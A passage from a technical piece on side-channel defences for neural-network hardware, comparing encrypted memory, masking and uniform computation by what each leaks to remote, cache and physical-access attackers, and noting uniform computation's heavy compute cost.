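| Encrypted memory | Nothing | Weights and data, but not the number of steps | Data on the memory bus, but not addresses or power use |
| Masking | Nothing | Nothing about the architecture | Weights, but not the layers |
| Uniform computation | Layer structure | Layer structure | Layer structure, but not weights |

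Fixing the response time doesn't stop an attacker with a probe on the chip, who can record when the network actually starts and finishes. Timing attacks still work when memory is encrypted, because deeper networks take longer to run either way.

Uniform computation protects the architecture against remote timing, local cache and physical-access attacks, because networks that perform the same operations in the same order have nearly the same running time, cache use and rough power pattern. It also requires the most computation of any defence for the architecture, with 23 times the arithmetic in the example above. Power use would still vary slightly with the weights, so a device that an attacker can hold would also need masking.
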